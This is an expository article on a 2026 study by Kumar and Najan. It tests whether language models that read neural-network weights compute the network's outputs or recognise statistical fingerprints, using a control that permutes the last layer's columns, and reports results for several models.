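A language model can also recognize a network's task from its weights without working out what they compute. Training leaves statistical traces, such as the sizes of the weights in each layer or the shape of their distribution, and some of these may correlate with particular tasks. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (Kumar and Najan, 2026) calls such traces fingerprints. A reader that relies on them could be right about thousands of networks without working out what any of them does with an input.

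| Control | What the reader gets | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld weights | The same prompt, with the shapes of the layers but no values | Guesses based on the prompt |
| Edit that keeps the function | Different numbers that compute the same thing | Answers that depend on irrelevant details |
| Edit that changes the function but keeps layer statistics | A different function with the same fingerprints | Answers based on those fingerprints |

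The easiest control is to withhold the weights from the language model and measure its baseline score. If the language model scores 60% with the weights and 55% without them, the weights account for at most five percentage points of its score.

Some edits change a network's weights but not the function it computes. One can reorder the hidden units along with all their connections or, in a ReLU network, double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it. Several evaluations in November 2026 used edits of this kind. A language model that changes its answer after such an edit has made a mistake, but one that keeps its answer may have computed the function or recognised a pattern in the weights that survived the edit. Reordering the units, for example, doesn't change the distribution of the weights.

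Shuffling the weights can't show whether a language model recognises fingerprints or computes the function from the weights either. It changes the function but also destroys many of the fingerprints, so accuracy would fall to chance in both cases. A control that distinguishes them has to change the function while preserving the fingerprints.

### Rewiring the last layer

Kumar and Najan's control permutes the columns of the last layer's weight matrix. Each column holds the weights from one hidden unit to all the outputs, so after the permutation, hidden units feed the outputs through one another's connections. The hand-built network for addition mod 2 that outputs h₁ − 2h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x + y) and h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1), is small enough to show the effect. Its last layer has two columns, 1 and −2. Swapping them gives −2h₁ + h₂:

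| x, y | h₁ | h₂ | Original output | Rewired output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

If an output above 0.5 counts as the answer 1, the original network adds mod 2 and the rewired one always answers 0. The two networks have the same first layer, and their last layers contain the same numbers, 1 and −2, so the average, spread and overall size of the weights are also the same. A language model that recognises addition mod 2 from such statistics will still predict 1 for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), while one that computes the rewired network's output will predict 0. Both will predict 0 for the other two inputs, so those are left out of the score.

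In general, the method applies to any network of the form

f(x) = Wφ(g(x)) + b

Here g is everything before the last hidden units' activation function φ, W is the last weight matrix, and b holds the biases. Rewiring replaces W with WP, where P is a permutation matrix. Because PPᵀ is the identity,

(WP)(WP)ᵀ = WPPᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

Permuting the columns of W does not change its singular values, because they depend only on WWᵀ, which stays the same. Each row keeps the same entries in a different order. The new function is f′(x) = WPφ(g(x)) + b, where P is the permutation matrix, and one forward pass gives its true output for any input.

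Some permutations leave the function unchanged. The second hand-built network for addition mod 2 outputs h₁ + h₂, so both columns are 1 and swapping them has no effect on the output. Kumar and Najan therefore use one set of inputs to choose a permutation and another to check that it changes answers.

A reader could also in principle notice a mismatch between layers, because rewiring preserves statistics within each layer but not relations between them. In the example above, the outgoing weight of the unit with the bias of −1 changed from −2 to 1. In 19 of the 24 small networks in Kumar and Najan's main study, the sizes of the weights into and out of the hidden units matched better before rewiring than after, though this statistic didn't help to predict the outputs.

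### A perfect score that does not count

Each of the 24 networks has four inputs, eight hidden units and three classes, for a total of 67 parameters. The reader receives the weights and 16 inputs and has to give the class the network assigns to each input. Unlike naming a game, this task doesn't require the reader to say what the network is for or how it works.

Kumar and Najan sent the prompts to a service labelled GPT-6.1 Sol, with tools switched off. The language model got every answer right (1.000) on the original networks, on versions with reordered hidden units and on the rewired versions. On every input where the original and rewired networks disagree, it gave the rewired network's answer. With the weights withheld, it scored 0.292, close to the one in three expected by chance.

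This looks like proof that the reader computes, but Kumar and Najan don't count it as a test of recognition. They require four things of such a test:

1. **Recognition must be able to succeed.** A predictor that sees only what rewiring preserves has to beat a constant guess by a preset margin on the original networks.
2. **The edit must work.** Reordering the units must leave the outputs alone, and rewiring must keep the layer statistics and change the quantity that the reader predicts in most of the networks.
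3. **The change must be specific.** If any random swap of columns had the same effect, a reader could predict the result without following the actual rewiring. Kumar and Najan added this condition after their first results on image networks.
4. **Someone must know which model answered.**

The first and third conditions must hold for the same quantity.

The perfect score fails the first condition. Two predictors based on layer statistics scored 0.294 and 0.258 on the original networks, no better than chance. With no detectable fingerprint to recognise, the reader's success on those networks had already made recognition an unlikely explanation. That left no explanations to separate by rewiring the networks. The reader also didn't see the original weights when it answered about the rewired networks, so it had no earlier answer to repeat.

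The fourth condition also fails. Kumar and Najan sent the same prompts under the label GPT-6 Astra and got identical final answers to every one. The service doesn't reveal which model produced the answers, so the two sets may not be independent.

Some other evidence suggests that the reader was computing. In a further experiment with networks of 67 to 4,099 parameters, it stayed at 100%, while the text it generated grew from about 690 tokens per prompt to about 14,400. A reader that goes through the network step by step needs more text for a larger network, while one that recognises a pattern has no obvious reason to write more. However, according to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457.

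A network for f with 1,991 parameters would be well within the range where this reader made no mistakes, but running a network is easier than recovering its algorithm. To recover the algorithm, the reader would have to compress what it computed into a short program. Rewiring doesn't test that, because a rewired network for f would probably compute a function with no short formula, and the reader could then be asked only about individual outputs.

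### Looking for a case that qualifies

Kumar and Najan searched for a natural case in two public collections of trained image networks, taking 60 from each. In the collection trained on CIFAR-10, layer statistics predicted a network's accuracy with an error 39% below that of a constant guess, as long as the predictor had been trained on other networks of the same type, so recognition could succeed. But accuracy after a random swap of two columns had a correlation of 0.975 with accuracy after the chosen rewiring, so a reader that merely predicted some damage could have given good answers.

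They then asked about individual images instead. The change was specific, since a random swap typically reproduced only 13.8% of the changed predictions. But recognition no longer worked, because the two predictors they tried matched the network on 22.0% and 21.5% of images, while always naming the network's most common answer matched it on 22.9%. Following a rule they had set in advance, they didn't run the language model they had prepared for this test.

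So they built networks in which the first layer shows which class each hidden unit mainly supports. These networks again have four inputs, eight hidden units and three classes. Of the first three inputs, the one with the largest weight into a unit has the same number as the unit's class. For example, a unit with weights of 0.2, 0.9 and −0.4 from those inputs supports the second class. Rewiring swaps the outgoing connections of two units that support different classes. The rule then gives the wrong class for both units, although the first-layer weights are unchanged.

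Kumar and Najan wrote a simple program that follows the rule and never looks at how the last layer is connected. On the original networks, it was right 94.8% of the time, almost as good as a program that ran the forward pass. On the inputs where rewiring changed the answer, the simple program gave the new answer only 5.7% of the time, while the forward-pass program was always right.

This was their second attempt. An earlier set of networks had narrowly missed a threshold that the researchers later judged badly chosen. They set a new criterion and generated 24 new networks, rather than relaxing the threshold for the earlier set.

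The researchers ran the language model, Qwen3.8-27B, on their own hardware, so its identity was not in doubt. It scored 87.5% on the original networks and 34.4% with the weights withheld. Where rewiring changed the answer, it gave the new answer 90.6% of the time and the old one 1.0% of the time. Its answers therefore didn't follow the rule, even though the rule was available to it. Most of the remaining replies either ran out of space or were ones the scoring program couldn't parse.

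Kumar and Najan then publicly registered their predictions and repeated the test on another 24 networks. Qwen gave the new answer 87.5% of the time and never the old one. A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, gave the new answer 77.1% of the time and the old one 4.2%. Two DeepSeek runs on different hardware agreed on only 38 of 72 answers, so single answers from language models that read weights deserve little trust, but both runs led to the same overall conclusion.

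Qwen needed reasoning to benefit from the weights. It wrote about 25,000 tokens per prompt when it had them. When the researchers switched off its reasoning in the repeat, it scored 41.7% on the original networks both with and without the weights. It either had no shortcut that worked without reasoning or didn't use one.

The control has caught the program that Kumar and Najan wrote for it to catch, but it has not yet caught a language model. Both models that passed did so on tiny networks with an artificial rule. Either might still rely on fingerprints when it reads a trained network, and nobody has yet found a case among trained networks that meets all four conditions.
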